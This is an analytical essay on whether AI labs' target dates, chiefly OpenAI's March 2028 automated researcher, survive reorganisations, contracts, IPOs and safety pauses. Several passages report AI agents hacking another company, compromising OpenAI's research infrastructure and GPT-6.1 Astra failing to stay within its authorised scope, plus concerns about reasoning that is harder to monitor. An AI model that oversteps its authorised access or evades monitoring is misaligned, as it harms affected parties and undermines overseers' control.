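| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Compute and priorities | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| LeCun, Meta, 2025 | Method | LeCun left, and Meta kept its method |
| Tworek, OpenAI, 2026 | Method, then compute | Tworek left, and OpenAI kept its roadmap |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Pace | Coxon left, and Anthropic announced no change in response |

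Anthropic's leaders did want the industry to slow down, but Reporter.gr noted that they had been asking for this before Coxon resigned.

None of these people left mainly because they thought the date was wrong. A researcher who expects AGI in 2035 can work happily at a company aiming for 2028. Staying is much harder for a researcher who lacks the chips to do the work or believes the work is dangerous. Resignations are therefore a poor guide to how many employees privately doubt a company's dates.

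### Who speaks in public

The public hears much more from researchers who lose these arguments than from those who win them. Whoever at OpenAI received the chips that the Superalignment team wanted had no reason to post about it. By Kokotajlo's estimate, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks left in 2024, and more than half stayed. Some of those who stayed may have thought Leike was wrong about the company's priorities, while others may have agreed with him but decided, like Hubinger, that they could do more from inside.

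Contracts can also distort what people say when they leave. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. While such terms were in force, a polite farewell was weak evidence that someone was satisfied. Public criticism like Leike's carried more weight because it might have cost him his vested shares.

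Employees who speak up can be effective if enough of them do it together. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing. But around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models was becoming harder to monitor. He had also been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

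Korbak and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. Korbak said a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

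The dismissals may discourage dissent even if they were justified. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues no longer knew which conversations with outside experts could get them fired. Employees who doubt the March 2028 plan might now wait until they leave to say so.

OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would place them inside the company. If those assessors could see how much compute each safety team requested and how much it received, they could report a shortfall while there was still time to correct it. The public learned of the Superalignment team's shortfall only after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

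## Do the goals survive reorganisations and changes of strategy?

OpenAI has kept March 2028 as the date for its automated AI researcher through a new agreement with Microsoft, an emergency over ChatGPT and a declared change of strategy. It has been less consistent about what the date refers to. The other companies have also reorganised, but most had no comparable date.

A company can keep a date and still abandon the goal, so it helps to check after each change whether the company has kept the date, the definition, and the staff, money and chips. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024 because the team had lost its resources, even though its deadline was still three years away and the wording of its goal had not changed.

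### OpenAI's new legal form

Until October 2025, OpenAI capped the profits that investors could take from its business. On 28 October it finished turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit that controlled the business before the change still controlled it afterwards. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

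This recapitalisation can't show whether research goals survive a reorganisation, because OpenAI announced its goals on the same day. It did affect OpenAI's resources. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Removing the cap on profits also made it easier for OpenAI to raise money. But OpenAI did not reserve any of the new computing for the automated researcher, and the same chips can run ChatGPT.

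### How a contract put a price on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave AGI a legal meaning. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that under this "AGI clause", Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once someone achieved AGI.

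Companies can't enforce such a clause without agreeing on what AGI is, and the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter is open to dispute. The 2023 agreement reportedly required instead that OpenAI's systems be capable of generating the $100 billion in returns to early investors. OpenAI would not have needed to earn the money first, but somebody would have had to judge whether its systems could, so any dispute over AGI would have been about a sales forecast.

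Until October 2025 OpenAI's board had the sole power to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The new agreement added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. The announcement did not say what definition the panel would apply. Six months later, the companies amended the agreement again:

| What Microsoft had | October 2025 | April 2026 |
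|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, without exclusivity |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

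Under the October terms, OpenAI had good reasons to declare AGI early. Suppose it earned $60 billion a year and paid Microsoft a tenth of that (both figures are invented). Getting a declaration verified one year sooner would then have saved it $6 billion. A verified declaration would also have given it back control over its research methods and let it sell access to its models through other clouds.

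Microsoft had the opposite incentive, though its 27% stake in OpenAI weakened that incentive. It would have recovered roughly $1.6 billion of the $6 billion through the higher value of its shares. It would still have lost about $4.4 billion a year, which is enough to justify legal action.

The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI too early, but OpenAI could still delay a declaration. The experts were to verify a declaration once OpenAI had made one, and the published terms gave neither them nor Microsoft a way to start the process. OpenAI might have waited to avoid a public rejection or the attention of regulators. A company that stays silent under such a contract may therefore believe it has AGI but have decided that announcing it isn't worth the trouble.

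The clause also affected OpenAI's research goals. Under the October agreement, the confidential research that Microsoft could use included models intended only for internal use or research. An automated AI researcher working inside OpenAI would probably have been such a model. If OpenAI had built one by March 2028 and persuaded the panel that it was AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to that research more than two and a half years before the end of 2030. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to call its automated researcher AGI, and Microsoft would have had a reason to disagree.

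OpenAI set a date for an automated researcher on the day it signed this agreement, and so avoided giving a date for AGI that either side could have used in a dispute. This may have been a coincidence. Altman's stated reason was that people had given the term AGI too many meanings, which is true regardless of the contract.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Exactly two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

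Since then, OpenAI's leaders have been able to say that AGI is near without threatening Microsoft's income. Four months after the amendment, Altman forecast AGI by the end of 2026, and a month later Brockman suggested that AGI might already be here. The timing is little evidence that the amendment prompted these remarks, since Altman had talked freely about AGI for years. But they deserve less weight than a formal declaration would have had under the October terms, because a panel would have examined the declaration and billions of dollars would have depended on its decision. OpenAI now risks little more than mockery if it wrongly claims to have built AGI.

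None of this changed OpenAI's March 2028 goal of an automated researcher. The published terms had never included that goal, so it could remain after the contractual meaning of AGI no longer applied, without anyone having to defend it.

### ChatGPT and the "third phase"

Altman's "code red" over ChatGPT, just over a month after the livestream, threatened the research goals more directly. Chen disagreed with some current and former employees about how much exploratory research suffered, but OpenAI did not change either date. By March 2026 it was calling the automated researcher its "North Star", and in September it said it had finished the research intern on time.

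The emergency may still have harmed the goal. OpenAI defined the intern only in September, so even a project that had fallen behind could have finished on time. The emergency may have disrupted the automated researcher less than other research, because the automated researcher depends on the same language models as ChatGPT. Work that makes ChatGPT better at long tasks probably makes a better research agent too. The emergency would have been a harder test for a goal that needed a different kind of model, like the one Tworek wanted to build.

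In June 2026 OpenAI changed its strategy more explicitly. Altman and Pachocki described a first phase of research towards AGI and a second in which OpenAI became a product company. The central question of the third phase would be how to make advanced AI "abundant, affordable, safe, useful, and easy enough" for everyone. They wrote that frontier capability was "only part of the job".

The automated researcher came first among OpenAI's three goals, ahead of accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". OpenAI kept the March 2028 date, but as a belief about how much of its research it might have AI systems do. The third goal also uses "AGI" in a new way, since a personal AGI sounds more like a phone app than the systems in OpenAI's charter.

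These goals compete for chips. Giving eight billion people a personal AGI for an hour a day would take about 330 million chips running around the clock if each person needed a whole chip, and about 3.3 million even if 100 people shared each one. In October 2025 Altman had imagined the research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI could leave the automated researcher at the top of its list for years while giving most of each new data centre to the personal AGI. So the order of the list doesn't show which goal gets the resources, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its compute among them.

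### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Google

Meta's repeated reorganisations are a weak test of whether goals survive, because Zuckerberg had never named a year for superintelligence and so had no date to move. The company created Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and put Wang in charge of its AI work. Within months it had split the organisation into four groups and cut about 600 jobs, and it later replaced its Llama models with a new line called Muse. Meta could have been concentrating its resources rather than retreating when it cut those jobs, since it was also spending heavily on a small number of star researchers.

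Microsoft's ambitions grew because of OpenAI's reorganisation. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it formed its superintelligence team the following month. The agreement limited how much compute Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI, but the limits were well above what developers then used to train leading models. A year later Suleyman wrote of safe AGI "in the next few years". Microsoft can repeat that phrase every year, so the goal could survive almost any reorganisation.

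xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions in passing. The merger could help xAI, because SpaceX can raise money on the strength of its other businesses, or hurt it, because rockets and satellites also need capital. Without a dated goal that describes a particular system, and a record of what xAI spent on it before and after, there is no way to tell which happened.

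In an earlier example, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Hassabis in April 2023. Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 did not change. That isn't surprising, since it was his own estimate and the merger could have changed it only by changing his mind about how fast the field would move. A reorganisation at OpenAI that took people or chips away from the work, however, would make its March 2028 date harder to meet even if everyone still believed in it.

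### Dates outlast definitions

| Event | Date | Definition | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recapitalisation, October 2025 | Announced the same day | Loose from the start | More computing under contract |
| OpenAI's "code red", December 2025 | Both dates kept | Still unwritten for the intern | Some moved to ChatGPT; how much is disputed |
| End of the AGI clause, April 2026 | March 2028 kept | AGI lost its role in payments; the researcher was unaffected | Free to sell through any cloud provider |
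| OpenAI's "third phase", June 2026 | March 2028 kept as a belief | Loosened to a share of research | Shared with two other goals |
| Meta's reorganisations, 2025–2026 | No year to keep | Unclear | New hires, then job cuts |
| Microsoft's new team, November 2025 | No year to keep | Unclear | New team |
| xAI's merger into SpaceX | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |
| Google's merger, 2023 | Legg's 2028 kept | No clear change | Two laboratories pooled |

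OpenAI has kept its target date of March 2028 while changing its definition of the goal, although in September 2026 it restored some of the stronger wording and again described the goal as a system. The date has probably stayed the same more because of publicity than research. If OpenAI moved it to 2029, newspapers would report a delay. Changing "autonomously" to "in tandem with our own researchers" attracts much less attention, although it could remove more than a year of work from the goal.

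However, the four OpenAI events all concern one date at one company, so they are closer to one case than to four. The date was also at least 21 months away each time, so keeping it had almost no downside. A strategy change in late 2027, if the system were still unfinished, would be a much better test.

Selection bias probably also makes target dates look more durable than they are. Outsiders remember March 2028 because OpenAI kept repeating it, but if a company sets an internal date and drops it during a reorganisation, nobody outside may ever hear of it. Altman has said that OpenAI missed earlier goals badly, but we don't know which ones, so we can't tell how many were dropped because of a change of strategy.

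The evidence is weakest on resources. Every company in the table can report a new team or a larger computing contract, but none has published how much compute a goal with a target date received before and after a reorganisation. Outsiders could use those figures to distinguish a goal the company still pursued from one it only kept on its website.

### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in June 2026 that they had submitted a confidential draft of an S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft on 1 June. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI announced its own a week later but had not decided when to list.

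Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its "third phase" essay alongside that announcement. Investors can value a company that sells useful products more easily than one that promises an automated scientist. That may help explain the emphasis on affordable products and the softer wording about March 2028, though a company with hundreds of millions of users had other reasons to emphasise affordable products.

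Once a company lists its shares, public investors can sue if its target dates mislead them. US law protects listed companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, but this protection does not cover statements made in an initial public offering. Lawyers would therefore much prefer "may achieve" to "will achieve by March 2028" in the offering's registration statement (Form S-1).

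Anthropic's case fits this imperfectly. Clark discussed his odds for 2028 with Axios in May, before the filing. The public S-1, filed on 26 October, warned that AI could progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports these warnings alongside one Amodei gave in September, when the filing was already under way. He warned that a swarm of AI-directed agents might be able to seize the whole internet in six to 12 months.

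So Anthropic's leaders still gave dates outside the filing. The difference in wording may also reflect the kind of document more than any loss of confidence. Risk sections describe what might go wrong, and companies preparing to go public commonly write sprawling ones, as an expert on public offerings pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic came closer to giving a date in an amended filing. It said it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still evaluating data, and it admitted that it had not always spotted major accelerations immediately. "Soon" has no deadline, but it is easier to hold a company to a threshold it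 has defined than to a phrase like "powerful AI".

In the same filing, Anthropic says it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Both can be true if Anthropic means to automate most of the work while people keep control. But an investor will expect faster progress after reading only the plan than after reading only the risks.

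Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that its listing filing shows commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion. Anthropic can afford those commitments only if it grows a great deal, which presumably requires better models, so a delay of a few years would be expensive.

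In the short run, the listing makes a delay easier for Anthropic to afford. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and raised another $26 billion privately. These sums total about $237 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion due within 12 months. On the day of the listing, Amodei argued that the stronger finances would help the company resist commercial pressure.

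Public shareholders can't force Amodei to hurry. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But investors can sell their shares, and many employees hold shares too. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the S-1 lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. If one of his predictions failed badly enough to damage that reputation, shareholders could lose money.

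OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*. It will have to decide whether to include its March 2028 target for an automated researcher in its S-1, and if so, whether to define the term more precisely than it has so far. If it lists in 2027, the deadline will fall within about 15 months of its first day of trading.

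## What happens to a target date when a company slows down for safety?

OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model. Neither company appears to have changed a published date as a result. The pauses were short or partial, and the dates were already uncertain by far more than a few weeks.

### OpenAI's summer pause

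In July 2026 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up. Pachocki, who had announced OpenAI's two target dates, signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He could have proposed a later date at OpenAI instead, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind. A government can slow every American laboratory at once.

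OpenAI soon had reasons to slow down anyway. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed, partly because a persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of entire runs, and then restored access. An automated researcher would also have to work alone for long periods, so OpenAI would have had to do much of this safety work before March 2028 in any case.

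On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in its safety framework, and moved all work on the model into more secure research environments.

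### Where the chips went

OpenAI reported that in the week after the August restrictions, its chip allocation to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while its allocation to other models rose 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall.

The other models' 17.2% rise in chips replaced 85% of the chips Astra lost when its count fell 59.2%, so they must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2). Astra's share of the total therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, and the total fell by about 2%.

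The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The baseline was also unusual. Most of the computing that Astra-class models used between 20 July and 6 August went on testing the new safety and security measures, so some of the 59.2% may have been tests that had finished. But researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra, so at least part of the shift was probably real substitution.

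How much such a pause delays a goal depends on how useful the replacement work is. Suppose that every chip had been contributing equally to the automated researcher, and that the restrictions lasted ten weeks:

| Value of a redirected chip, compared with before | Progress lost each week | Delay after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2% | 2 days |
| Half | 9% | 6 days |
| None | 15% | 11 days |

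If progress is a sum of separate contributions, the delay would be less than two weeks even if the redirected chips were useless, because three-quarters of the chips were never working on Astra. But if the next step towards the goal is an experiment that only works on an Astra-class model, everyone has to wait for it, and ten weeks of restrictions can delay the goal by the full ten weeks.

Building an automated researcher probably involves both kinds of work. Researchers can build tests and repair tools using a weaker model, but at some point they have to train the strongest one. We can't tell from data on chips how soon that point comes, so we can't conclude that the pause was harmless to the March 2028 goal. The data do show that a company can easily keep its chips busy during a pause, which is a problem for anyone who wants a pause to slow the field. OpenAI has suggested that discussions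 of pacing should cover what companies do with the chips that a restriction frees.

### One company, two messages

On 6 September, OpenAI announced its AI research intern and reported "strong progress" towards its March 2028 target. The same day, Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The Next Web wrote that this read oddly coming from the man who runs research at "the company shipping fastest".

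The two messages are compatible if the date describes what OpenAI will do while nobody coordinates, and the essay describes what Pachocki would like everyone to do. He wrote that OpenAI's focus on recursive self-improvement did not mean he thought greatly accelerating the research was the right collective choice. But if every laboratory takes this position, none of them slows down.

Pachocki promised that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed", but he didn't say what would make it necessary. He thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was that people will need them to defend against other AI systems, for instance by finding and closing security holes first. But he also expected progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring. If he is right, OpenAI's work on safeguards in the summer was partly work toward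 its March 2028 goal.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" among his colleagues at OpenAI over how far and how fast the race could safely go.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His view had hardened, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, because companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He proposed that each company first let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He thought this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, governments would try to reach agreements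 with authoritarian states.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two without asking anyone to stop training models. Adding that time to OpenAI's target would move it from March 2028 to March 2029 or March 2030, a large change for a dated goal.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, but he did not propose a later date. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis also supported the essay, while President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and Beijing dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic. Without support from either government, the companies could only act alone or by voluntary agreement.

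OpenAI took one of those steps within weeks. Altman and Brockman later wrote that in September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". They did not say how long the pause lasted or estimate the cost. At the end of the month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had also dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

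Cancelling a release need not delay OpenAI's March 2028 research goal, since its own staff can still use the model. The model's tendency to stray outside its instructions, which led to the cancellation, is more worrying for that goal because it makes the model a poor candidate for running a research project with little supervision.

OpenAI had better models within months of the September pause. By 22 November, as thezvi noted, it was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 Astra and of a still stronger internal model. OpenAI may have done the most expensive part of training these models before September, so we can't infer from this how much time OpenAI lost to the pause.

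### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced on X that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to make the model more secure and better aligned. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and safety had not improved enough by January.

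This pause was also partial. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for only some of the lost time. But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others were following. If they stay there, their absence could slow Anthropic's next models for longer than six weeks. Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it finished testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

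Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date or will see when training starts, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The post adds that the delay was already public, because Anthropic had told investors in its S-1 of 26 October that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

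I think the earlier disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity after its listing, but outsiders still can't check its length. Embedded evaluators could check it if they saw the training schedule before and after a change. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) criticizes laboratories for so far giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

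The delay also contrasts with Anthropic's decision in February to drop the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nine months later, it delayed a major training run although no rival had agreed to do the same.

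So Anthropic waited longer than its new policy required. But it chose the length of the delay and will decide when its safeguards are good enough, whereas the old pledge was meant to bind the company even when waiting was expensive. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead. He promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would know.

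### A speed limit on self-improvement

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a rule that would affect dates for automated AI research more directly than a single delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Meanwhile, it can still use the model for safety and security work. He wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let regulators extend the wait.

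Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait for a new one, so the time they lose depends on how much faster the new one would make their research. If it would make research 1.3 times as fast, then in a 90-day wait they do what they could have done in 69 days with the new model, and lose 21 days. In a 14-day wait, they lose about three days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses rise to 45 days and seven days.

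The rule would therefore delay research only slightly while AI helps modestly, and more as each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A company that produced a major new model every four months would lose about two months a year to a 90-day wait at a 1.3x speedup, and four and a half months at 2x. If Congress applied the rule to all companies, the delay over the 16 months between Amodei's essay and the end of March 2028 could make OpenAI miss its date.

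For now only Anthropic has adopted a waiting period, and the short version would barely affect its schedule. The waiting period would also be difficult to enforce, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and some research, such as a better way of finding bugs in training code, could count as either.

### Limits based on perplexity

A date tells a company when to arrive, whatever condition its safeguards are in by then. On 22 November Pachocki proposed a threshold instead, a level of capability that no developer would pass until it had met a safety condition. The measure he chose was perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token in a text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its logarithm:

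log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln qᵢ

N is the number of tokens, and qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next at position i. A model that was always certain and right would score 0, while one that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of company code that it keeps out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column below converts each score into the chance that the model typically gave to the right token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms):

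| Log-perplexity | Chance given to the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects new abilities |

The differences look small next to the abilities in the last column. Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy to guess, so a small improvement in the average can come from a large improvement on the few tokens that require understanding what the program does.

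Pachocki's reason for hurry was a forecast rather than a target. He warned that "as soon as 2027" AI-driven research could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, and AI systems might find many of them in quick succession, as they had with open problems in mathematics. His evidence that this has begun is limited. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, but the company attributed that mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

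He expected AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to match the potential acceleration in pretraining. So he wanted developers to agree on a first limit, and on what they would have to achieve before going past it. His example of such an achievement was a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Such a limit could make OpenAI miss its own target. If an automated AI researcher needs a model beyond the first limit, OpenAI can only have one by March 2028 if somebody finds a better way of monitoring before then. If a weaker model is enough, the limit wouldn't affect the date. Nobody can tell which is true, because the proposal doesn't include a number for the limit.

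### Problems with the measure

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Laboratories use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

The third weakness is the most serious for a safety limit. thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company made its models far more capable in that time by teaching them to reason step by step. If developers had agreed in 2023 to a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, they could have built nearly everything that followed until late 2025 without breaking the agreement. A company that reaches a perplexity limit today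 would have a strong reason to move its chips to reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI's researchers moved theirs from Astra to other models. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

The unknown floor makes it hard to space the limits sensibly. Suppose the floor, the part of the score due to unpredictability in OpenAI's code, is 0.6. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has then removed 37.5% of its avoidable error (0.06 out of 0.16). If the floor is 0.3, the same improvement removes only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so a small step between limits might not be cautious.

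Comparing scores between companies is a more practical problem, and it can be partly solved. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are harder to guess. If two equally good models each make errors that add up to 80 on the same file, one that divides the file into 100 tokens scores 0.80, and one that divides it into 80 tokens scores 1.00. Suleyman suggested measuring the error per byte of text, which removes this difference. Microsoft had already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies could compare scores directly because they use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. Other companies would need a shared test that none of them had trained on.

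*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also raises a mathematical objection by showing that the measure doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it rewards confidence too. On a test where every question has two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time but gives its answers only a 55% chance scores 0.62, where lower is better. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its answers an 80% chance scores 0.50, so it looks better although it makes twice as many mistakes. This matters more when a regulator compares models from different companies than when a company follows its own models over time.

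Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of how it was measured. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of data.

Pachocki concedes the point I find most awkward, which is that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for those that will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit is most useful just before a dangerous ability appears, but perplexity can't be used to predict when that will be. Developers can still use it to recognize when they have reached a range where surprises are likely, which they can't do with a target date. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was at least a much better basis for pacing than the amount of computing, because companies now gain so much from using their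 computing more efficiently.

Anthropic has not published comparable scores. thezvi thinks securities law may be part of the reason, since the company's quiet period after its listing lasted until 14 December, and investors might ask why such an important number was not in the S-1.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned the idea into two principles. They want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

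The first principle goes further than Pachocki's because Altman and Brockman would apply it even to perfectly aligned AI. They argue that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. But perplexity only compares models with one another, so it can't by itself show how far above human intelligence a system is.

Their post doesn't give a number for the first threshold, set a date for agreeing on one or name a body to check compliance. It says the condition for passing the threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well developers can tell what a model is doing and why, but doesn't say how monitorable a model must be. Pachocki's earlier post also did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence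 Metric* (2026).

Altman and Brockman may have left these questions open so that other companies could help decide them, since rivals are unlikely to accept a limit OpenAI set just beyond its own best model. In the meantime, the proposal constrains nobody. OpenAI could have set a provisional limit for itself, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait.

### Why the dates have not moved

OpenAI seems to have last clearly restated its March 2028 target on 6 September, after the summer pause but before the September one. Altman and Brockman's post doesn't mention the target, but that is weak evidence of a change, because the post is about limits and doesn't discuss OpenAI's other research goals either.

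Anthropic had no comparable target date to move. Amodei's "year or two" is broad enough that a six-week slowdown would not change it. According to thezvi, the company also told investors in its S-1 that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

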